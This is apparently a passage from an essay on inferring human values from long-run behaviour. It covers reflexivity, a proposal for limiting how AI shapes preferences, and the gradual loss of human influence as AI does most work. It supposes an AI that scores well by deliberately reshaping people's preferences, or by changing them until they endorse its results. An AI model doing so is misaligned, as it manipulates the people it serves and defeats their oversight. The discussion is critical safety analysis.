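Estimating the target again every year would track changes in people's values, but also changes that the AI had caused. Suppose the residents spend 55% of their evenings on walks and 45% on films. Each year the AI steers a tenth of all evenings towards whichever pastime has the higher log-frequency estimate, and on the rest people split their time as they did the year before. After ten years, they walk on 84% of evenings. The estimated difference in reward has grown from 0.20 to 1.68, and the AI has caused most of that difference. Rodemann and colleagues call the general problem reflexivity. People react to the conclusions that others draw from observing them, which can make those conclusions invalid.

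An AI that looked ahead would have a reason to change the residents' preferences on purpose. If it will be judged by their future preferences, it can score well by giving them preferences that are easy to satisfy.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats preferences as a trajectory that the AI helps to shape. In its model, a person's next preferences and beliefs depend on their present ones, on what the AI does, and on how it presents the options. The paper draws on Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing methods favour preferences from different points on such a trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning favour the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours later judgements, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people now. A thirty-year average of human actions and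 outcomes gives most of its weight to the past.

One cautious rule would accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that followed the rule would often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits instead:

- The AI should not create conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
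- At the end of the period, the person should still endorse how things went.
- The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
- The AI should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

An AI could meet the endorsement requirement by changing the person until they approved, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. In the example of walks and films, if people would have kept walking on 55% of evenings without the AI, a limit of five percentage points would stop the AI in its second year. But it is hard to know what people would have done, because no one can observe the same town both with and without the AI.

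Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's preferences already lead to discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases, limiting the AI's influence would protect the harm, which is also the conclusion of the moral argument. They leave the choice of baseline, the size of the limits and the way to measure them to future work, and report no experiments.

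### When outcomes depend less on people

Even an AI that never tried to influence anyone could weaken the connection between outcomes and human interests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people. Companies need workers, who have money to spend as a result, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the US, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

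If AI does most of the work, this dependence fades. Workers no longer receive most of the money, so companies no longer have to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated security forces can't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies could also last longer, since they could spread without a healthy human community. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't.

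The danger for the long-run proposal is that the records would still look normal. Suppose residents buy from local shops 70% of the time when they choose for themselves, and automated purchasing systems do so 20% of the time. If people make 90% of the purchases, local shops get 65% of them, and the log-frequency estimate favours local shops by 0.62. If people make only 10%, local shops get 25%, and the estimate favours other sellers by 1.10. The residents want the same thing in both cases, and the pattern can be just as stable.

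Kulveit and colleagues judge how likely this future is mostly by reasoning about incentives, because no society has yet managed without human labour. Their closest real example is states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. People might keep their influence by owning AI companies or by taxing them. But if citizens rely on the state for their income, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that economic power can buy political and cultural influence, so a loss in one area can spread to the others.

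They recommend tracking how much influence people still have, for example by measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. An observer of the town would similarly need to know whether a person or an AI made each recorded decision. Keeping only the decisions that people made would remove some of the distortion, although AI may have influenced those too. Using only records from before AI became widespread would avoid its influence altogether, but would tie the estimate to the values of that time.
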